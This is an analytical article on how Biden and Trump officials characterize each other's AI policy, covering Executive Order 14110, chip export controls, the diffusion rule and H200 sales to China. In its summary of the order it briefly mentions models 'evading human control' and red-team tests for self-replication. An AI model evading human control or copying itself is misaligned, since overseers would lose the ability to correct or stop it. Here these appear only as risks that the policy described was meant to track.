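# How Biden and Trump officials characterize each other's AI policy

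## What did the two administrations do about AI, and who speaks for them?

US artificial intelligence (AI) policy changed direction in January 2025, when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president. Biden's administration had collected information from the companies that build the most powerful AI models and limited foreign sales of the chips those models run on. Trump's administration withdrew much of this policy within four months and turned to speeding up domestic construction and expanding foreign sales. Officials who made policy in each administration have criticised the other's work ever since.

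The Biden and Trump administrations disagree about how much the government should oversee AI companies inside the country, and about export controls. These controls require a government licence to sell certain goods, here advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, to certain countries or buyers. Almost everything in dispute is an executive order or a Commerce Department regulation. Congress passed none of it, so a new president could undo much of it quickly.

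### Biden's executive order and the AI Safety Institute

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and mostly instructs agencies. Section 4.2 contains the main duties for private companies. In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require regular reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon, powering cyberattacks or evading human control.

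A developer had to tell the government about its training plans and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers. It had to disclose who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real events and self-replication.

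Nobody can be certain what a model will be able to do before it exists, so the order set interim reporting thresholds based on computing power. The reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and power. A cluster of that size would take about twelve days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could change these thresholds later.

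Section 4.2 of the order required a company to describe its safety measures but let the company choose them. It did not require the company to ask permission before training or releasing a model, or to fix problems its tests found.

Biden gave federal agencies a much longer list of tasks. NIST was to write safety guidelines within 270 days, and the Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether models could assist with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Other agencies were to ease visas for AI specialists, consult the public on models whose weights anyone can download, and study risks to power grids and banks. Some tasks pointed towards binding rules. Biden told agencies to take steps to make safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, and asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing" the training and release of models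 that might help with weapons. He also told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework. Critics who call the order the start of a regulatory programme can therefore cite its text, although the programme had barely begun.

In November 2023 the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test advanced models. Companies took part by agreement, and the institute had no power to block a release. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

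### Biden's controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, imposed the first broad limits on AI chips for China in October 2022. BIS set out the terms in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Sellers needed a licence to send China the most advanced computing chips, the machines for making them, or parts for supercomputers. Americans also needed a licence to help certain factories in China make advanced chips. BIS would refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories by default and decide case by case for foreign-owned ones.

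A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security closed gaps in these rules. The 2022 definition of a restricted chip had depended partly on how fast the chip exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, had designed versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. The bureau dropped that criterion in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) and added a limit on computing power relative to a chip's size. It also extended the licence requirement to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate, and to more countries through which chips might reach China.

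Some of today's argument already appeared in public comments on the earlier rule. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered 43 responses to that rule. One commenter called it so complex that only a small group of specialists could understand it. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American sellers. BIS rejected the complaint about complexity but simplified some provisions. In reply to the warning, it shared the concern about controls that the United States imposes alone and said it meant to keep them as focused as possible.

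The diffusion rule of January 2025 reached far more countries. BIS released it on January 13, a week before Biden left office, and exporters had until May 15 to comply. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then sorted countries into what both sides call tiers:

- The top tier consisted of eighteen partners, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany and France. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), no restrictions applied to sales there. That is slightly too simple. Under the legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a buyer still had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission.
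- China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes formed the bottom tier, where BIS would presume against a licence.
- Everyone else, including India, Poland and Switzerland, fell in between and faced quotas.

BIS set the quotas in units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. One advanced chip of the time counted as about 15,800 units.

| Buyer in the middle tier | Limit | Approximate number of chips |
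|---|---|---|
| Any one buyer placing small orders | 26.9 million units a year, without a licence and outside the country's quota | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licensed buyers in one country | 790 million units for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| The same, where the government had signed a security agreement with Washington | Up to double | 100,000 |
| A company with "national" trusted status, per country | 633 million units in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

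Companies from the United States or the eighteen partners could seek "universal" trusted status, which would let them build data centres in middle-tier countries without drawing on those countries' quotas. Companies with this status could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and no more than 25% in all of them combined. American companies with the status also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

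Trusted status came with heavy security conditions. A data centre had to meet the government's own standard for sensitive cloud systems and have an outside assessor check it every year. Its server rooms could not have windows, and it needed either a roving guard or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response. The operator had to have no ties to the militaries of embargoed countries, remove Chinese-made advanced chips from its supply chain and account to BIS for its chips twice a year.

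The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. It exempted models with published weights, and the threshold for restricting a closed model would rise as the best published models improved.

In the preamble to the diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) feared that advanced models would help hostile governments and groups with weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, but it also expected large benefits where trusted companies ran such models securely. In its fact sheet, the White House added the commercial aim of having the world's AI run "on American rails". Trump officials have a similar aim in promoting the American AI stack, the combination of US-made chips, models and applications. The disagreement over the diffusion rule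 is largely about whether quotas help or hinder that aim.

### What Trump changed

Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, in a general order listed in the US Code notes on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which takes up less than two pages of the Federal Register (2025) and imposes no duties on companies. Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He gave three advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, so some of the earlier work stayed in place until the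 review.

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rescission. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". For the time being, Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, only told his staff not to enforce the rule, and the bureau promised to formally repeal and replace it later. The same day, BIS warned industry about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. The 2022 and 2023 controls on China stayed in force, although the Trump administration later allowed sales there of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that those controls covered.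 It also allowed sales of the weaker H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall below the controls' limits and which had needed a licence only since April 2025, when the administration began requiring one.

The AI Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025. Ford (2025) reported in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that it treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security in a race with China. The plan has three parts, which CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* lists as "Accelerate AI Innovation", "Build American AI Infrastructure" and "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security". Three accompanying executive orders dealt with faster permits for data centres, exports of the American AI stack, and federal purchases of AI models that the administration considers ideologically biased. The plan is a list of recommendations to agencies and has no legal force of its own. One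 recommendation is for the renamed safety institute to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, so government testing continued under the new president, at least formally.

By the end of 2025 the administration had turned its attention to the states, several of which had passed AI laws while Congress had not. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it he accused Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and objected to "50 discordant" state standards. As an example, he cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false answers.

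The goal is preemption, the use of federal power to override state laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump told the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on that list would lose part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards, and his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill was not to override state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or the states' own use of AI.

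### The seven officials

The quotations below are public statements by people defending policies they helped make. Some spoke while in office, on behalf of their administration. Others spoke after leaving, when they could talk more freely but still had a record to protect. Several also have business interests in AI.

David Sacks, the most combative of the seven, is a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He became Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto in January 2025, serving part-time, which allowed him to stay at his firm. He sold some of his technology holdings but kept others under White House ethics waivers. He argues for light regulation and strong demand for American technology, both of which would tend to favour such investments. He left the post in March 2026 to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

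The council's other co-chair is Michael Kratsios, who has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) since March 2025. He was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term. Between those jobs, he was an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

Sriram Krishnan joined the White House in early 2025 from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI companies. He worked closely with Sacks as senior policy adviser on AI and has since left.

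Dean Ball was an adviser at OSTP from April to August 2025 and the main staff author of the AI Action Plan. He then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He published most of his work about either administration before or after his time in government.

On the Biden side, Ben Buchanan was the White House special adviser on AI until January 2025 and worked on the executive order and the chip policy. He is an academic who writes about AI and national security, and he went from the White House to Johns Hopkins University.

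Arati Prabhakar, Kratsios's predecessor, directed OSTP from October 2022 to January 2025. She had earlier run NIST and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and worked in venture capital.

Alan Estevez headed BIS from 2022 to January 2025, after a long career at the Pentagon. When he announced the chip controls of 2022, he promised to do "everything in our power to protect our national security". The diffusion rule came out in roughly his last week in office. He has since worked at a law firm. Firms that practise export law earn fees from companies that need BIS licences, so he has a professional stake in the subject, though it is hard to say whether it favours stricter or looser rules.

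## Why do Trump officials call Biden's AI policy fearful overregulation?

The first section of the AI Action Plan is titled "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". According to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *AI Governance at a Crossroads* (2025), the plan is meant to free companies from the "bureaucratic red tape" of the Biden years. The four Trump officials share that aim but object to different things. Sacks objects to the costs companies bore, Kratsios to the Biden administration's attitude, and Krishnan to obstacles to building data centres and power plants. Ball objects mainly to regulation that was still to come.

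### Sacks on the burden to companies

A week after Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order, Sacks wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released R1, which ranked among the world's ten best models although DeepSeek had used fewer and weaker chips than its American rivals. Sacks has also described the order as "100 pages" of burdensome regulation.

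It is fair to call Biden's order a hundred pages long, since its 36 pages of small type in the Federal Register would fill roughly that many typed pages. But the length is a misleading measure of what companies had to do, because most of the order assigns work to federal agencies. Its only binding requirements for companies were to report on their models, tests and computing clusters. Companies did not need a licence to train or release a model in the United States. Only Biden's export rules required licences.

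The reports took staff and lawyers' time, but only at companies working at enormous scale. In December 2024, more than a year after Biden signed the order, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said that the largest American AI providers planned to spend $300 billion on data centres and energy in 2025. An industry planning to spend that much was not hamstrung, though nobody can say what the companies would have spent without the order. The success of R1, a Chinese model, is also weak evidence that the order's paperwork held American companies back, and Sacks's post named no American model that the order had delayed. The White House's wording, which Fox Business also quoted, was more careful. It said Biden's requirements "would stifle" innovation.

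Some of Sacks's hostility comes from cryptocurrency policy, the other half of his White House job. He told Fox Business that Biden's officials had "prosecuted and persecuted" crypto companies while refusing to tell them the rules. That complaint does not apply to AI, because Biden's order set numerical thresholds in advance that let developers work out whether they had to report.

Critics have a stronger point about the order's legal basis. According to the National Law Review's *Winning the Race* (2025), Biden's oversight of advanced models rested on "authorities such as the Defense Production Act". The Act is a defence law, and Congress never voted on reporting rules for AI companies.

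Buchanan answered the charge before Sacks made it, in a conversation with Allen six weeks before leaving office. In the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he says the administration "tried to take a light touch on AI, including in the executive order". He stressed that the AI Safety Institute issued nothing binding and that companies worked with it on a "100 percent voluntary basis". OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it examine models before release, and Buchanan said engineers at AI companies welcomed the help because they knew little about biology and the government knew a lot. This is all true of the institute, but Buchanan also summed up the administration's record as "no AI regulation", which leaves out the compulsory reports.

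Prabhakar had responded to the argument about China in July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order. In Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages*, she said good regulation is "like having brakes on a car" because it "actually lets you go faster, once you know that you're in control". She added that people would have to trust AI before anyone got its full benefits. Buchanan made a similar argument about railways, saying that early trains crashed constantly, but ran faster and with fewer accidents after companies and the government agreed on safety standards.

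The two defences are not fully consistent, since Prabhakar argued that regulation helps and Buchanan argued that there hadn't been any. Buchanan's railway example supports Prabhakar's argument better than his own, because Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory in 1893. Neither comparison shows that Biden's reporting rules made anyone faster. At most, one can say that the rules did no visible damage in fourteen months.

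### Kratsios on fear

Kratsios talks more about motives. *Trump's tech and science policy chief* (Mathews, 2025) reported that in April 2025, in his first public remarks after his Senate confirmation, he accused the Biden administration of leading with a "spirit of fear". He told Fox News that Biden's officials had "a fixation on what I would call harms" and gave too little thought to what AI could do for the country. In September he told a Senate subcommittee that the Trump administration was approaching AI "not with fear, but with responsible boldness", and that America's comfortable lead of 2020 had shrunk by 2024 (Kratsios, 2025). Biden's order was in force for only the last fourteen months of that period, so it can explain little of the decline.

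Michael Kratsios made his harshest attack at CSIS on July 30, 2025, a week after the AI Action Plan appeared. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he said Biden's officials were "manically obsessed with existential risk", meaning the danger that AI could destroy humanity or do comparable damage. He said they believed the government's only purpose was to reduce that risk, and that the result was a "complete assault" on the industry. But he also said the government had a duty to test whether models could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that experts in the national laboratories were well placed to do it. He objected to making that work the centre of AI policy, when the Trump plan treated it as one of about ninety tasks.

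The Biden administration appears to have worried about many kinds of risk. Buchanan said Biden's order reached "from healthcare to hiring to housing". In her Fortune interview, Prabhakar cited both biological threats and the wrongful arrest of a Black man after a facial recognition error, and said, "Neither of those is acceptable." Kratsios complained at CSIS that some people at the time took "safety" to mean diversity and inclusion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials cared only about catastrophe. The broader complaint, that Biden's team spent much of its effort on things that could go wrong, has more support, since both of Prabhakar's examples are harms.

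Before he returned to government, Kratsios described the same policy more favorably. In late 2023, when he was an executive at Scale AI, he called the new order "interesting" in a discussion published by the consulting firm AlixPartners. He said that the makers of large language models now had to share test data with the government, that Biden had not created a new AI agency, and that NIST's testing standards "could be very valuable for the larger industry". In testimony to a House committee that year, he credited the Biden administration with recognising "the value of red teaming and test and evaluation". Scale AI's *Key Elements to Ensure American Leadership in AI* went further, calling the order and the budget office's accompanying guidance "foundational steps".

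Scale had a commercial reason for that warmth, because a government that wanted more testing was good for its business. The House testimony praises a public event, supported by the Biden administration, where more than two thousand people tried to break eight language models on a testing platform Scale had built. Kratsios then joined an administration that had promised to scrap the order, so his incentive to praise Biden's policy in 2023 had become an incentive to criticize it by 2025.

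His tone changed more than his views did. In 2023 he said that many people saw the order leaning towards Europe's "precautionary principle", under which governments regulate harms before they occur, and that some in the industry thought it premature. In office he made the same complaint more bluntly and as his own. But his 2023 account of the order was more accurate. At CSIS he said Biden had set "very weird, arbitrary limits around pre-deployment testing". The order did not limit testing; it required anyone who crossed a threshold of computing power to report information. One can fairly call that threshold arbitrary, since computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

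Kratsios has also changed his emphasis on NIST. Since returning to government, he has told a technology industry audience that Biden's officials "hijacked" the agency and "turned it into a safety model evaluation agency", according to FedScoop. The criticism is consistent with his view that NIST should work out how anyone can measure a model reliably, which he regards as an unsolved scientific problem. He told CSIS that such standards would help a bank, for example, check that a model does not leak customer data. He is less keen on NIST running the safety tests. Still, the order he calls a "disaster" also directed NIST to write guidance on testing.

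Kratsios's best economic argument is that complicated rules favor large companies over start-ups. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (February 2026), he said that a focus on "speculative risks" in AI policy "entrenches incumbents". He was speaking about AI policy in general and international forums in particular. He had explained earlier at CSIS, while discussing state laws, that a company worth trillions has enough lawyers to comply with complicated rules but a start-up does not. This worry is reasonable for many regulations but fits Biden's order poorly, because the main reporting threshold was high enough to exempt start-ups and cover only incumbents. However, the much lower threshold for models trained on biological data could have covered smaller firms, and the Commerce Department was free to lower either threshold.

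### The government's own use of AI

Kratsios told Fox News that fear had made Biden's officials "very reticent" about using AI to make agencies more efficient. The White House Office of Management and Budget set the rules for agencies' use of AI in a 2024 memo, M-24-10, which required them to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them. Under Trump, the office replaced that memo with M-25-21 in April 2025, and the AI Action Plan credits the new memo with "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration".

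Trump's memo kept most of the provisions in Biden's. Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two memos in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* and found five areas of agreement and two of disagreement. Both writers criticize Trump's position on discrimination, which makes their finding of continuity more persuasive.

| Provision | Biden's M-24-10 | Trump's M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
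| Named types of high-impact AI, such as tools for criminal risk or benefit claims, presumed to need safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Chief AI officers and a council across agencies | Yes | Yes |
| No use of high-impact AI until safeguards are in place, with waivers available | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, human oversight and appeal | Yes | Yes |
| Public inventory of AI uses | Yes | Yes |
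| Bias | Reduce unlawful discrimination, other harmful bias and losses of equity | Reduce unlawful discrimination |
| Notice to people subject to high-impact AI | Required | Dropped |

The two changes matter. Trump separately told agencies to stop treating disparate impact as unlawful discrimination. That doctrine covers practices that unintentionally hurt one group more than another, which is how biased software usually works. The new memo preserves a right to appeal, but someone who loses a benefit because software flagged them for fraud may never learn that there is anything to appeal. Friedler and Selbst also doubt that the Trump administration will apply its own rules faithfully.

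But Trump's budget office evidently disagreed that Biden's safeguards were too fearful, because it adopted the core of them. The safeguards also did not stop agencies from using AI. The 2024 inventory lists more than 1,700 uses, of which agencies marked 227, about 13%, as high-impact. That June, Prabhakar held an event called "AI Aspirations" on research into AI for public missions, according to Hendrix (2024), *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*. In October, Biden signed a memorandum of nearly 40 pages, partly about using AI in national security. His executive order had required it, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

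### Krishnan on builders

Krishnan has talked less about AI models than about building infrastructure. At the 2026 Hill & Valley Forum, a meeting of technology investors and politicians, he said the administration had set out to "undo what the Biden administration [was] doing" and to secure the energy America needs to win the AI race. He said the AI Action Plan would "make it easy for our builders to build" power capacity and data centres, through faster permits and executive orders. He has also repeated Sacks's advice to let American technology companies "cook". These quotations come from the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a group that tracks corporate influence in government.

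Biden's officials wanted data centres too. Buchanan told CSIS that White House leaders had met the heads of AI companies, chipmakers, data centre developers and utilities in September 2024 to find the bottlenecks, and that companies had since reported faster permits. He was glad that private firms were paying for it all. In January 2025 Biden issued an order on building data centres on federal land. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview soon after he left OSTP, Ball says Trump's team rescinded the order because land was not the real constraint and because he disliked making the government a landlord that could write demands into the lease.

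Krishnan's "undo" makes sense mainly as a complaint about the conditions attached to building data centres. Buchanan wanted the new centres to run on clean power and said that faster permits did not mean lower environmental or labour standards. A developer in a hurry could reasonably see these conditions as obstacles. Buchanan thinks the Trump team has failed developers on energy. He said in late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that he had expected it to do much better and that it had cut important power projects because they were solar.

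### Ball on what was coming

By March 2026 Ball was also attacking the Trump administration, over the Pentagon's decision to label the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology*, an episode of Derek Thompson's podcast, Thompson asked him how the two administrations differed on AI. Ball called Biden's approach "ominous" and full of "foreshadowing of regulation to come". Unlike Sacks and Kratsios, he also conceded, "I think it's exaggerated, sometimes, how much they themselves actually regulated." He thought Biden's officials had put up "the scaffolding" for a significant regulatory regime, probably in a second Biden term or a first Harris one.

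Ball also says the two administrations had different aims for AI policy. Biden officials, he said, cared most about very large models trained in giant data centres, possibly on federal land near military bases. Their approach felt to him like the Manhattan Project, a race to build one big model "after which everything is different". Trump officials also want those data centres, but Ball says they think the harder problem is getting businesses and agencies to use AI and reorganise their work around it.

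The contrast Ball draws is accurate about priorities but too sharp as a description of what Biden's officials believed, at least by the time they left office. Buchanan has argued since 2020 that computing power matters more than anything else in AI competition, and he told ChinaTalk that this conviction drove the Biden team's early policy. But he also said that building the best models is only a third of the contest with China. The other two parts are spreading American AI around the world and using it in national security. He compared the danger to the tank, which Britain and France invented and Germany learned to use. He admitted that his team had managed only "the very beginnings of gestures of an answer" on reorganising the intelligence agencies around AI. Buchanan gave this account a year afterwards, when adoption had become a more popular subject.

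Ball's scaffolding claim is much harder to check than Sacks's claim about burden, because it is about a term of office that never happened. Anyone can check Sacks's claim by listing the duties the order put on companies and looking at what the companies did next. The best evidence for Ball is that some of the tasks the order gave to agencies pointed towards binding rules. Kratsios read the order that way in 2023, when he said that agencies were to start "thinking through what a regulatory regime would look like". Buchanan says the agencies met every deadline in the order, and that the administration hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build the government's AI capacity.

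None of this shows what the capacity was for. Buchanan told CSIS that "we have laid a foundation" and that many of the vital decisions on AI and chips were "still to come", which is close to Ball's image of scaffolding. But Buchanan was talking about national security and competitiveness, and he expected the Trump team to continue most of the work. A government can hire experts because it plans to regulate an industry, or because it wants to understand a technology that, as Buchanan pointed out, it neither invented nor paid for. Even in a second term, a president would probably have needed Congress to impose binding rules on AI models, and Congress had passed none. Ball's concession that people exaggerate the actual regulation is more credible because it weakens his own side's case. His prediction about the second term is an informed guess, and written plans for that term, if any exist, would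 be better evidence than either man's account.

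## What do the two sides say about each other's chip export rules?

The two administrations disagree about chip sales to China and about sales to most other countries. Trump officials say Biden's diffusion rule offended friendly countries and left an opening for Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Estevez answers that the rule let those countries buy plenty of chips as long as they kept them secure. Trump has also allowed sales to China that Biden's officials would have refused, and they accuse him of giving a rival the one thing it cannot make well for itself. A person could agree with Trump officials about unrestricted sales to a country like Poland and still oppose all sales to China.

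### Sales to the rest of the world

Sacks complained that the diffusion rule had made diffusion "a bad word". Technology investors use the word for the spread of a new product, and Sacks thinks the race with China is about whose technology spreads. He would consider it a win if, for example, 80% of the world's computing ran on American technology. He told an industry audience that if Huawei is everywhere in five years, with 80% of the market, "that means we lost", according to CIO Dive.

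Krishnan uses the same measure. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he says "the metric is market share", by which he means the world's use of the whole American AI stack. He suggested tracking it by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The administration cannot yet measure progress toward this target because tokens are hard to count, especially for Chinese systems.

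His main example is the 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), the agreement commits partners in the region to build data centres aligned with the United States and to buy American chips. The reasoning is plausible, because a country that has paid for Nvidia hardware and trained its engineers on it has good reasons to buy more, and American companies can also sell it models and applications.

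Estevez defended the diffusion rule in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. He said a vetted company in a country that had an agreement with Washington could get "a hell of a lot of chips", more than anyone would really need in a short time. In his view, the rule mainly attached security conditions to large purchases, including limits on who could use the chips remotely. He also said he "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors in that rule", but didn't say which ones.

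His claim about volume is only partly right. The rule set quotas, and even a company with national trusted status could have installed only about 320,000 advanced chips in any one middle-tier country by 2027. Most countries would probably not have wanted more. But Krishnan said in September 2025 that Elon Musk alone had about 500,000 chips and planned to have a million of a newer type within months. A Gulf state that wanted a data centre that large would have hit the limits, unless an American cloud company with its own, looser allowance built it.

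Estevez is closer to the Trump officials on chip exports to the Gulf than their rhetoric suggests. He worried less about smuggling there than about Chinese companies renting the chips from abroad. He sees "no problem" with Trump's deals with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia if they include rules on security and remote access.

When his interviewer said Trump had scrapped the diffusion rule, Estevez objected that the administration had only stopped enforcing it: "It's still on the books." The official record supports him. After Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to look at the supposed rescission, the Commerce Department said the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department formally removed it. In its May 12 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*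 (2026), GAO accepted this and concluded that the blanket refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. BIS had sent the White House budget office a draft in February expected to rescind parts of the diffusion rule, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Estevez's remark is now out of date. On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in its client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau kept a few provisions, including one that applies American controls worldwide to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

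The regulation that removed the diffusion rule also brought back some of what Trump officials had disliked about it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which were all in Biden's middle tier. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass chips on. The new regulation sets no country quotas and exempts most sales to American-owned buyers. Still, BIS had criticized the diffusion rule for treating dozens of countries as second-tier, and officials in Singapore or Brazil could now make the same criticism of its replacement.

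The new regulation also covers remote access to chips. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to an alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When Estevez left BIS, a Chinese company could therefore still legally rent chips it could not buy, as long as they were in a third country. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. That is the performance of roughly 760 advanced chips from early 2025.

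Estevez had told The Wire China that this gap needed closing, and the Trump administration did what he wanted on this point. But in January he had predicted that Trump's deal with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would prevent significant changes to export controls in 2026, according to Covington, his law firm.

### The H20 and the H200

Biden's rules were based on processing power, so Nvidia designed the H20 with mediocre processing power and a large amount of fast memory. Memory matters a great deal for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. The H20 outperforms the H100, a flagship chip that Biden had barred from China, at inference. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025, when a White House official spoke of "bipartisan and broad concern", but allowed them in July.

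Buchanan gave this account of the chip in a New York Times essay that month, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Ceding leverage*. He called the reversal "a profound mistake" made for the sake of "one chipmaker's near-term profits". He wrote that American companies sold more than 10 million AI chips a year, while China could make only about 200,000, a figure he took from the Trump administration. He argued that the controls had been working. DeepSeek had reportedly failed to follow up its breakthrough because it could not get H20s, and its chief executive had repeatedly named chip restrictions as his greatest obstacle.

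Comparing 10 million with 200,000 is crude, because the first figure is American companies' worldwide sales and the second is Chinese production. But Buchanan says each Huawei chip performs worse than an advanced American one, so the true gap was wider than fifty to one. Trump's officials supplied the lower number, which is hard to reconcile with their fear that Huawei will soon take over foreign markets. A company that can barely fill one large data centre at home has little to export, although Sacks was talking about five years.

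Trump himself had imposed the restriction on the H20 chip that he lifted in July. Buchanan's essay is weaker for not explaining why the Biden administration, in which he served, had left the chip unrestricted.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. Buchanan and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, responded in *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy* (2025). They put the H200 at about six times the power of the H20. Huawei did not expect to match the H200 before the end of 2027. Buchanan and Pottinger also objected to the 25% fee the government would collect on each sale, writing that national security "shouldn't ever have a price".

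Sacks defended the decision on The Hugh Hewitt Show, a conservative radio programme. He said that under a bipartisan policy going back to Biden, China could not buy leading-edge chips but could buy "lagging" ones, and that the H200 had become a lagging chip. He is right that Biden let Nvidia sell weaker chips to China and that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are better. But Biden's rules set a fixed performance limit that did not rise when Nvidia released new chips. "An H200 is multiples better than the line that we had drawn," Estevez said, and he would not have allowed the sale.

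The decision also made an assurance from Krishnan partly out of date. Three months earlier, he had defended the H20 sales by saying, "We're not giving them our best", and by arguing that China was not getting the chips "in enough quantity". His first point still holds for the H200, because Blackwell remains off limits. On quantity, the conditions published in the Federal Register let Nvidia send China up to half as many H200s as it ships to customers in the United States. Sellers must also show that the exports will not use factory capacity needed for American orders, and buyers must screen their own customers.

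Those conditions took effect in January 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The review may not have been very thorough. Three people quoted anonymously in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

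Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government held up most of the chips. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under Chinese import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips had taken much of the market by then.

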